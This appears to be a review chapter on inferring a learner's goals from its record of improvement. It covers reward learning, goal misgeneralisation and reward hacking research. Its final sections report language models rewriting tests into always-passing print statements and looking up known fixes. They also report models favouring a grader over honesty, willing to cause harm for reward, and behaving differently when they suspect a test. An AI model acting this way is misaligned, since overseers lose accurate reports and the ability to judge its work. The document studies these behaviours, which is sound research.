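Suppose c is 0.1. If one answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30, its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11. If a second answer's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10, its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.07, which is 0.18 lower. A third answer that rises from 0.02 to 0.06 has the same implicit reward as the first, because its probability has also tripled. It is still less likely than the second answer, so an observer who saw only the later model would probably rank it below the second, even though its implicit reward is higher.

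The formula gives the true reward gaps only if the later model is optimal for this KL-regularised objective, which a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't. If the true gap between the first two answers were 0.4, the optimal model would prefer the first by about 27 to 1. The later model in the example prefers it by only 3 to 1, so training would be far from finished, and the formula would give a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.4.

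Stopping early can also reverse the order. Suppose a model chooses among three answers by the softmax rule and takes one step up the gradient of its average reward:

| Answer | Old probability | True reward | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.19 | 0.594 |
| B | 0.02 | 1.0 | +0.01 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.0 | −0.20 | 0.386 |

Answer B is the best, but the model gives it so rarely that one step hardly changes its score. Its probability even falls slightly, from 2.00% to 1.99%, as A becomes more likely. The implicit reward therefore ranks A above B. An observer who knew that the model was following the gradient could divide each change in score by the old probability. For a learning rate of 1, this gives 0.38 for A and 0.58 for B, which is the right order and gap. Observers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same two checkpoints, depending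 on what they assume about the training.

The formula also doesn't show when the assumption is false. If both models give every answer some probability, there is always a reward for which the later one is optimal. If the observer mixed up the two checkpoints, it would get the same rewards with the opposite sign, and they would fit just as well.

### Recovering a reward from a trained language model

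Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a training reward from language models' outputs instead of their probabilities. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF normally uses a reward fitted to people's judgements, but here the reward came from a toxicity classifier, so the researchers knew the reward they were trying to recover.

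They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original one, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher. The fitted reward was a single linear layer on top of the original model's internal representation. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, it classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. (The abstract gives the top figure as 85%.)

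This is a weaker test of inferring a goal from behaviour than the accuracy suggests. Joselowitz and colleagues sorted the text by toxicity before fitting the reward, which gave the method the distinction it was meant to find. The fitted reward even matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the true reward did, which suggests that it had learned from the labels as well as from the model. The trained model did make some difference, though, because accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when the original RLHF had gone badly.

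An observer who didn't know the goal would have to compare unsorted outputs, and another of the paper's tests gives some idea of how hard that would be. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% before RLHF to 6.7% after. If we treat these figures as the share of toxic outputs and draw one output from before RLHF and one from after, only the earlier output is toxic in about 12% of pairs, and only the later one in about 6%. In the other 83%, the two outputs don't differ in toxicity, so the observer learns nothing about it from comparing them. Among the pairs that do differ, the later output is the non-toxic one about two-thirds of the time. For the larger model, whose probability only fell from 23.7% to 22.2%, it is the non-toxic one 52% of the time.

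Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to retrain the models from the same starting point. The smaller model ended with a toxicity of 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after the original RLHF, a difference well within the variation between runs. The larger model ended at 22.3%, but this is weak evidence about the recovered reward because training on the true reward had hardly changed that model.

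A simpler experiment in the same paper bears on whether bad attempts are useful to watch. The smaller model completed short sentences with toxic or non-toxic adjectives, and the researchers varied how many of each the method received. With no toxic examples, 64% of the completions that the reward classed as non-toxic really were. This rose to 74% as the researchers added toxic examples, but adding more non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones made the results worse. The researchers suggest that a few informative bad examples may be more useful than many similar good ones, which is also the hope behind learning from a learner's early mistakes.

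The study compares a model before and after training, without using the checkpoints in between. Even with sorted examples, the data didn't determine a single reward. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the fitted reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model, and examined eight that classified toxic text about equally well. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mainly gave high rewards to harmless ones. They see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits a particular use. But an observer can't tell from good classification alone which reward the model was trained on.

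## Which wrong rewards also fit a record of improvement?

Suppose a robot makes three attempts to move forward. It covers 1, 2 and 3 metres, and stays upright for 10, 20 and 30 seconds. A reward of 1 point per metre puts the attempts in the right order. So does a reward of 0.1 points per second upright, which gives each attempt the same total as the first reward. T-REX's ranking loss is 0.75 for both rewards, so an observer who has only the ranking can't choose between them.

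The two rewards disagree about behaviour that isn't in the record:

| Behaviour | Distance | Time upright | 1 point per metre | 0.1 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1 m | 10 s | 1 | 1 |
| Second attempt | 2 m | 20 s | 2 | 2 |
| Third attempt | 3 m | 30 s | 3 | 3 |
| Fast run that ends in a fall | 10 m | 10 s | 10 | 1 |
| Standing still | 0 m | 60 s | 0 | 6 |

If these are the options, an agent trained on the first reward will run even though it will fall, and an agent trained on the second will stand still. If the learner's goal was distance, the second agent is useless, even though its reward fits the record perfectly.

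The same ambiguity affects anything that increases with practice. As learners get better at a task, they often survive longer, move faster and more smoothly, and make longer attempts. The order of the attempts doesn't show whether these changes are the goal, a means to it or a by-product. T-REX compares clips of equal length, so its network can't fit a ranking by length alone, but it can still reward smoothness or speed. This ambiguity is probably why its reward for Pong favoured long, close games.

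Watching more attempts helps rule out features that fit by coincidence. Over three attempts, a feature unrelated to practice has a one in six chance of rising from each attempt to the next, so an observer who measures 100 such features should expect about 17 to fit. Over twelve attempts, the chance is about one in 479 million. But a feature that does rise with practice will fit however many attempts the observer sees.

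### Accurate rewards that fail

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion for cases where this happens during reward learning.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) provide the most systematic evidence in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They gave the observer far better data than it could expect from watching a learner. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and mixed in between 0% and 100% random actions to produce 324 attempts of varying quality. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of attempts correctly, and fitted a reward model with the same loss as T-REX. The model's inputs included everything that the true reward depended on.

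In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. In the other two tasks, a robot has to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked pairs of new attempts correctly, and how often agents trained on each reward succeeded.

| Task | Correct rankings | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
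| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because reinforcement learning failed to optimise it. On Reacher, the failing agent trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The worse agent also scored higher under the learned reward in the other two tasks.

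In the feeding task, nearly every attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front of the face, so the learned reward increased as the spoon moved backwards, even past the mouth. The agent moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. On Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also gave a small bonus for speed, because fast movement and high reward were weakly correlated in the training data.

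### Optimising a slightly wrong reward

A small error of this sort hardly affects accuracy but can outweigh the intended goal once an agent optimises the reward. Suppose a learned reward gives 1 point for reaching the target and 0.01 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the recorded attempts never exceed 5, the speed bonus is at most 0.05 and rarely changes which attempt ranks higher. An agent that learns to spin at a speed of 200 earns 2 points from the bonus, twice the reward for reaching the target.

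A test set made the same way as the training data can't reveal this, since it contains no fast spinning. More data of the same kind didn't reliably help either. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, accuracy on Reacher rose from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%, but the agent's true return went from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. An agent trained on the true reward got −5.6. In the feeding task, the extra data raised success from 6% to 44% and then 60%.

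Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the agent for straying from the behaviour in the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the recorded behaviour, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. None of the four penalty weights they tried helped. The agents did even worse, apparently because they could exploit errors in the classifier as well as errors in the reward. Tien and colleagues still think a better-designed penalty might work.

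Some of their other findings concern problems that an observer of a learner is likely to have:

- Irrelevant features made matters worse. On Reacher, the agent's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of them that the reward model could see, and removing them all improved it drastically. But an observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell which features are irrelevant. In the feeding task, removing them didn't help, because the confusion involved the spoon's position, which does matter.
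- Missing features were worse still. When the reward model couldn't see the food in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. The agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, so the missing information was essential for inferring the goal but not for achieving it.
- Wrong labels did damage that accuracy didn't reveal. A simulated user who mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs produced rewards that were at least as accurate on test data as those from perfect labels, but led to far worse agents. A time-based ranking usually contains many more errors than this.

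This last result seems to conflict with the finding of Brown and colleagues that T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper. The difference may come from the task. When Tien and colleagues tested HalfCheetah, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the agent trained on the true reward above the agent trained on the learned one. They attribute this to the simple goal, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a feature directly available to the model. Hopper's goal is similar, so success on these robots is weak evidence that the same methods would find a goal made up of several parts.

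On Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that attempts with added noise led to agents at least as good as those trained using a real learner's attempts. They took the learner's attempts from successive checkpoints, as Brown and colleagues had done.

### What unlimited data would leave open

More varied data would separate distance from time upright. A single comparison between the fast run and standing still would be enough. Other ambiguities would remain with unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues worked out what they are for several kinds of evidence:

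| Unlimited evidence | Changes to the reward that leave no trace |
|---|---|
| Policies that take every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational policies | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to steps that no attempt can reach |
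| Perfect comparisons of whole attempts | The same changes as for noisy comparisons, multiplying by a positive constant, and perhaps others |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Changes to impossible steps only |

The noisy comparisons come from a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and they reveal more about the reward than comparisons from a judge who never errs. Suppose three attempts have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward, and 0, 2 and 3 under another. A perfect judge ranks them identically under both, even though the two rewards can favor different choices. A gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst attempt is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than the middle attempt under the first reward and worse under the second. Over many repetitions, the noisy judge's comparisons would distinguish the two rewards, because the judge would rank the worst attempt above the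 middle one 27% of the time under the first and 12% under the second.

Time order doesn't supply this information. A later attempt may be no better than an earlier one because of luck, a plateau or a relapse, and these errors needn't become rarer in the way the formula requires as the gap in value grows. The observer also sees each pair of attempts in only one order, so it can't count how often the order would have been reversed.

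The second row of the table includes a less familiar ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. The action's average reward is 1 if A gives 2 and B gives 0, if A gives 0 and B gives 2, or if A gives 1,000 and B gives −998. A learner who knows the odds will behave identically in all three cases. If the building is then changed so that the action always leads to A, the action's value becomes 2, 0 or 1,000, depending on which reward the observer has picked.

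Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action's outcomes change between the old environment and the new one, evidence from the old one is consistent with any average reward for that action in the new one. The result covers any evidence that depends on the reward only through action values, which includes optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies. It requires that the reward can depend on the next state, so an observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action avoids this particular problem.

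### The same record, the opposite goal

All these theorems assume that the observer knows how the reward produces the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) removed that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, mistakes and biases, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.

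Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The proof is one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. So whatever an agent does to try to help a person, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. They describe three explanations that are very short once one has the policy:

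- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation, including the true one, must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than these three. Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner flip it back adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so a person's true goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

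The last part of the argument is that explanations people would find reasonable are longer. A reasonable account has to quantify a person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they would pay for chocolate, and explain why the shift is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, which has no settled definition. But the reversed-goal problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, since it arises for any explanation the observer might prefer.

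The argument also covers learners, because a state can include everything that has happened so far. The robot's behaviour across its first three attempts is then a single policy. One explanation of its record is that its goal was to go 1 metre, then 2, then 3, and it succeeded every time. Another is that its goal was to stay where it was, and learning kept making it worse at that.

The update rules that observers invert have the same symmetry. In the earlier example of a gradient learner whose parameters changed by (0.3, −0.1), reward weights of (3, −1) with a learning rate of 0.1 fit the change exactly as well as weights of (−3, 1) with a learning rate of −0.1. In soft policy improvement, reversing the signs of both the reward and the entropy weight leaves every update the same. LOGEL excludes the reversed answer by requiring a positive learning rate, which is a sensible assumption but is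 not derived from the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity can't account for this agreement, people must already share some normative assumptions. They hope a few of these assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data.

### How much do assumptions about learning restore?

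Modest assumptions about learning rule out some of the strange explanations. If the goal stays the same between attempts, it can't have been 1 metre, then 2, then 3. If the learner has no regret in the long run, its goal can't be the opposite of what it settles on, because every further attempt would add to its total regret.

However, the no-regret assumption doesn't exclude a learner with no preferences, because such a learner has no regret whatever it does. This is one way to see why Abdel Sadek and colleagues could prove that a no-regret learner reveals only its best action. Their stricter Boltzmann assumption does exclude a learner with no preferences, because under it such a learner would end up taking every action equally often.

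The no-regret assumption can also help distinguish distance from time upright. Suppose 3 metres is the furthest this robot can go, and it keeps repeating its third attempt. If its goal were time upright, it would be losing 30 seconds on every attempt, since it could have stood still for 60. Its average regret would never shrink, so the observer can reject time upright as the goal. A ranking method can't make this inference because it ignores attempts the learner could have made but didn't.

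But the inference needs a long record, and after three attempts the no-regret assumption rules out no rewards. The observer also has to know that the robot could have stood still for 60 seconds. Real learners also get stuck, as the HalfCheetah did when it crawled in its early attempts, although it would have gone faster upright. If it had crawled for longer, an observer who assumed no regret might have concluded that it valued crawling for its own sake.

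Petriconi and colleagues argue that even an observer who correctly assumes how the learner learns may discover only what the learner believes about the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because following the Boltzmann rule exactly would require a perfect estimate of the reward.

An observer can recover more about the learner's goal under stronger assumptions. For example, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* recovers the learner's expected return, but the observer has to see the learner's parameters.

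### Better attempts and shuffled orders

An observer can also test a recovered reward by holding back the learner's latest attempts, fitting a reward to the earlier ones, and checking whether that reward ranks the held-back attempts higher. This test is a version of Brown and colleagues' extrapolation plots, but it doesn't require the true returns. It would detect a reward that stops increasing at the best attempt used for fitting.

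The test can't expose a feature that keeps rising along with the goal. In the opening example, a reward for time upright, fitted to the first two attempts, correctly ranks the third highest. The rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments also ranked new attempts well. A bad result isn't conclusive either, since T-REX's reward for Q*bert extrapolated poorly but still led to a very high score.

Another test is to shuffle the attempts and fit the reward again. If the fit is just as good, the original fit was no evidence that the reward had captured anything. Three attempts are too few to pass this test. A reward based on distance can fit the true order with a positive weight and the reverse order with a negative one, so a third of all possible orders fit perfectly. With twelve attempts, only 2 of the 479 million possible orders do.

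A flexible neural network may fit any order, even a shuffled one, so the observer should compare how well networks trained on the true and shuffled orders predict pairs that neither has seen. This comparison shows whether the order contains a real pattern, but not which pattern is the goal, because shuffling destroys the order's links with distance and with time upright equally.

### Changing the environment

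To separate two features that rise together, the observer can look for an environment where they don't. On a slippery floor, where running fast means falling early, a learner rewarded for distance should eventually behave differently from one rewarded for staying upright.

New environments can also resolve the ambiguity about rooms A and B. In the first building, the action leads to each room half the time and has an average reward of 1. Suppose that in a second building it leads to A three-quarters of the time, and the observer works out that its average reward is 1.5. Then only rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B fit both buildings.

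The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a general result from 2022 about observing a learner in several environments. A learned reward is guaranteed to transfer, even if the observer hasn't identified it completely, when the environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no table is a weighted sum of the others. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is less optimistic, but it concerns evidence from a single environment. They also suggest combining several environments, because most kinds of evidence from a single one leave similar ambiguities.

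These results assume that the observer has the right model of how behaviour follows from the reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer without such a model cannot separate a person's goal from their irrationality, however many environments the person is observed in. Learners are harder still, because a new environment makes them beginners again. If the robot falls during its first attempts on the slippery floor, its reward may give little weight to staying upright, or it may not have learned how to do so.

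### Distances between rewards

Researchers who know the true reward can measure how far a learned one is from it. They can't simply subtract one from the other, since harmless changes such as shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to solve this problem. EPIC first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is

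√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation. In the paper's tests, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would perform, even in unfamiliar environments. The observer can calculate this distance without training an agent.

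The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on which steps are compared. We can see this by applying the same formula to whole attempts in the opening example. Over the robot's three attempts, the totals for distance travelled and time upright are identical, so the distance between the rewards is 0. Adding the fast run and standing still changes the correlation to −0.54 and the distance between the rewards to 0.88.

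Tien and colleagues saw this effect in practice. A larger reward network was closer than a smaller one to the true reward on the states in the training data (EPIC distance 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that an agent visited while training on the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598). Someone comparing the networks only on the training data would have chosen the wrong one. Rewards learned from noisy labels showed the same reversal.

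*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another weakness of EPIC, which removes shaping by evaluating a learned reward on steps unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. The paper proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for the environment's dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when few of the possible steps are available, as would be normal for someone watching a single learner.

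*STARC* (2023) gives a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, optimising one instead of the other loses at most a small part of the gap between the best and worst policies, and if the distance is large, the loss can be large too. The paper also proves that no distance built like EPIC can guarantee a small loss when the distance is small.

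An observer can't use any of these distances to check whether its reward is right, because it has no true reward to compare with. It can still compare two rewards that it has learned, for example from different halves of the record. A large distance between them suggests that at least one is wrong, but a small distance may mean only that both contain the same mistake.

### Keeping many rewards

Instead of choosing one reward, the observer can keep all those that fit. If the reward is a fixed number of points per metre plus a fixed number per second upright, many combinations give the robot's three attempts totals of 1, 2 and 3:

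| Points per metre | Points per second | Third attempt | Fast run | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | 3 | 19 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The four rewards match on what the learner did but differ widely on what it never tried. An observer who maximizes the average of the four will choose the fast run. One who maximizes the worst case will repeat the third attempt, which is safe but gives up the chance of doing better than the learner.

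Bayesian REX makes this approach practical for neural networks. Earlier Bayesian methods had to solve the task again for each candidate reward, which could take hours or days. Bayesian REX only has to check how well each candidate explains a ranking. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports that the method can sample tens of thousands of rewards, in proportion to their probability given the ranking, in minutes on a laptop. The observer can then calculate a score that a policy will exceed under, say, 95% of the sampled rewards. In a later version of the paper, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), the method drew 200,000 samples for each of five Atari games, and its agents beat T-REX's in three.

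The method's uncertainty covers only the rewards it can represent. If no feature measures distance, all the sampled rewards may imply that the robot's goal is to stay upright. The calculation also assumes that errors in the ranking are independent. When ranking by time places a whole group of attempts too high, for instance because they share a new gait, the sampled rewards will all favor that gait, and the observer will be confident in the wrong reward.

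### Asking the right question

The easiest way to choose between distance and time upright is to ask the judge which is better, the fast run or standing still. If the observer first considers the two goals equally likely, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the answer "the fast run" raises the probability of distance from 50% to 99.3%. Comparing the second and third attempts again would leave it at 50%, because both rewards imply the same answer. A good query is therefore one for which the remaining candidate rewards imply different answers, and a collection of samples like that of Bayesian REX is a convenient way to find one.

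Asking more questions helps less if nobody chooses them carefully. Tien and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, sampled ten of its attempts, compared them with one another and with all earlier attempts, and updated the reward and the agent. After 50 rounds, the reward still had a very low test error, but the agent still performed poorly. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and they labelled every new pair without looking for the most informative ones. The experiment does show that even correct labels on the agent's own bad behaviour may not be enough to make it perform well.

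Queries also require someone who can answer them. A person learning to cook could say which of two dishes they were aiming for, though a beginner may not yet know. A learner that wants to hide its goal might refuse to answer, or lie. For this reason, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* assumes that an observer facing an adversary can only watch what the learner happens to try.

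## Is what a learner gets better at what it was meant to do?

An observer who has ruled out every rival reward and knows exactly what rises as the learner practises may still not know what anyone wanted. For example, a girl's parents might pay her a euro for every piano piece she plays without a mistake, and over a year she plays more and more of them. The euro is the signal that drives her learning. Her goal, in the sense of what she would pursue elsewhere, might be money, music, or finishing practice so that she can go out. Her parents want her to come to love music. If she discovers that easy pieces earn as much as hard ones, she may play more and more perfect pieces all year without coming to love music.

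LOGEL and the inversion of soft policy improvements are designed to recover the signal, because a learner's updates depend on the signal, not on what anyone meant by it. Researchers have found cases where the signal differs from the learner's goal, cases where it differs from the designer's intention, and cases where the signal fits both but the goal and the intention differ.

### A coin that never moved

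CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward matched what the designers intended. The agents became good at the game, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner keeps its skill in a new environment but uses it to pursue something other than the reward it trained on.

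*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It ran right past the coin instead of seeking it out, so the small difference may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Someone watching the training would have seen the agent get better at reaching the coin and, equally, at reaching the right-hand end. The agent faced the same ambiguity, because its rewards fitted both goals. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in IRL. They expect learners to settle on whichever goal is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or is rewarded more often along the way.

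Even "go right" does not fully describe what these agents had learned. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. A policy consistent with these estimates would have stopped at the wall, where they were highest, but the agents ran through it in all 114 cases. An observer would therefore have inferred a different goal from the critic (reach the wall) than from the behaviour (go right).

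Chance can also determine which goal a learner ends up with. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Repeating the same training with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, could change which object an agent preferred. So even an observer who knew the signal and the training procedure perfectly could not tell from them what a particular learner would pursue elsewhere.

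When a learner does badly in a new environment, the observer has to decide whether it has lost its skill or is using that skill to pursue a different goal. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid by calculating, from each path, the probability that the learner was heading for some square rather than following a rule that had no goal. The probability was over 99.9% for a learner that walked efficiently to the goal's old position, and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, and the researchers concede that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

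### Better scores for worse work

CoinRun's designers rewarded what they wanted, but designers often reward only an approximation of it. Reward hacking is when the learner finds a way to raise its score under such a reward without doing the intended task.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed this step by step in two small language models that were learning to program. A model earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if the code passed all the tests. It also had permission to edit the tests, though nobody prompted it to. The same pattern appeared for both models with each of five random seeds:

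| Training steps | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Often rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own code failed | Low reward |
| 10 to 25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems | Low reward, because the problems were hard |
| 25 onwards | Replaced the tests with print statements that always pass | High reward |

The signal and the researchers' intention stayed the same throughout, but the observer would infer a different goal depending on when it stopped watching. If it stopped at step 25, ranking later attempts higher would put honest attempts above attempts to edit the tests, so a reward fitted to that ranking would penalise editing. If it kept watching, edited tests would come last and rank highest. This second ranking reflects the signal more accurately, but it is the opposite of what the researchers wanted the models to learn.

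The honest phase depended on which behaviour earned reward. On easier problems, the larger model kept solving them honestly and never returned to editing the tests, although the smaller one did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, successful cheating began sooner. An observer who saw only the larger model on easier problems could have mistaken it for a model that would not cheat. Wu and Tang built this environment to make cheating easy to study, and they don't suggest that companies normally let models edit their own tests.

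Real training environments offer less obvious shortcuts. Coding agents often practise on old bugs from public software projects. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that the project's files may accidentally include later changes, so an agent can look up the true fix with a single command. Many new forms of reward hacking appeared in the later stages of training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that installed a particular release of a library to read its source code, and another that went to fetch the relevant file from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Either approach can pass the tests, but passing this way doesn't show that the agent worked out the repair from the bug report.

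An observer who sees only a rising pass rate would think a learner was getting better at programming, when its commands might show that it was getting better at finding existing answers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repair tasks. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. This is one model's judgement of another after training, so it doesn't tell us how the habit developed.

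According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score goes with real quality early in training, but stops doing so reliably when training pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the scoring system can't judge well. If so, early improvement is better evidence of the designer's intention than late improvement.

However, the early period can be very short. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model in training to answer legal questions that learned to raise its reward by refusing to commit to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. A time-based ranking of its answers would rank evasive answers higher after less than a tenth of the training.

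Sometimes the behaviour that increases is an unintended by-product of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that successive models underlying ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. According to Rogero's summary of the explanation, OpenAI had created a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit. The company had wanted a more playful style, but an observer who ranked the models by release date might reasonably have concluded that it wanted the goblin mentions that its reward model favoured.

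### Pleasing the grader

A learner may also come to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows the developers' intention, so watching a model improve can't show which of the two it is.

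Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI language model, before any safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy read the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that forced them to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. The table shows how often they broke it:

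| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the same checkpoint had before reading any documents, perhaps because both sets of documents discussed honesty so much. This makes each early figure hard to interpret on its own, but comparing the two is still fair. In a broader test across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader on coding style also rose on average during training, though the amount varied by task.

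What a model pursues outside training can depend on whether there is a grader. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model at the AI company Anthropic on 80 real training environments in which they knew it could cheat. The model was willing to do serious harm for a high score when there was a clear grader, but it appeared to behave as its developers would want in tests without one. An observer who used only tests without a grader would have missed the problem.

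Cheating can also spread to tasks the model has not practised. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one model's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a different task. Another model's rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Cheating on the practice task was therefore some guide to what these models would do elsewhere, even though the people who set that task didn't want the models to cheat.

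### Learners who know they are watched

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because a model may recognise a direct question about the grader as a test. In one of their examples, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a similar choice as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. A reward-seeker that recognised the test would make the same choice as a model loyal to users.

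A learner who knows she is being watched creates a similar difficulty. Suppose a dance pupil practises jumps whenever her teacher is in the room, because she thinks jumps impress him. Her jumps will improve, and he may conclude that she loves jumping, though her improvement is better evidence of what she thinks he likes. If he comes to expect jumps and praises them, the record of her improvement will seem to confirm his conclusion.

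A learner's attempts are better evidence of her goal when she believes nobody will see them. If she practises turns when she is alone and jumps when the observer is there, the difference shows that the jumps were for his benefit. But he needs to know what she believes, not just whether he was watching, because she may also practise jumps when she is alone if she suspects a hidden camera.

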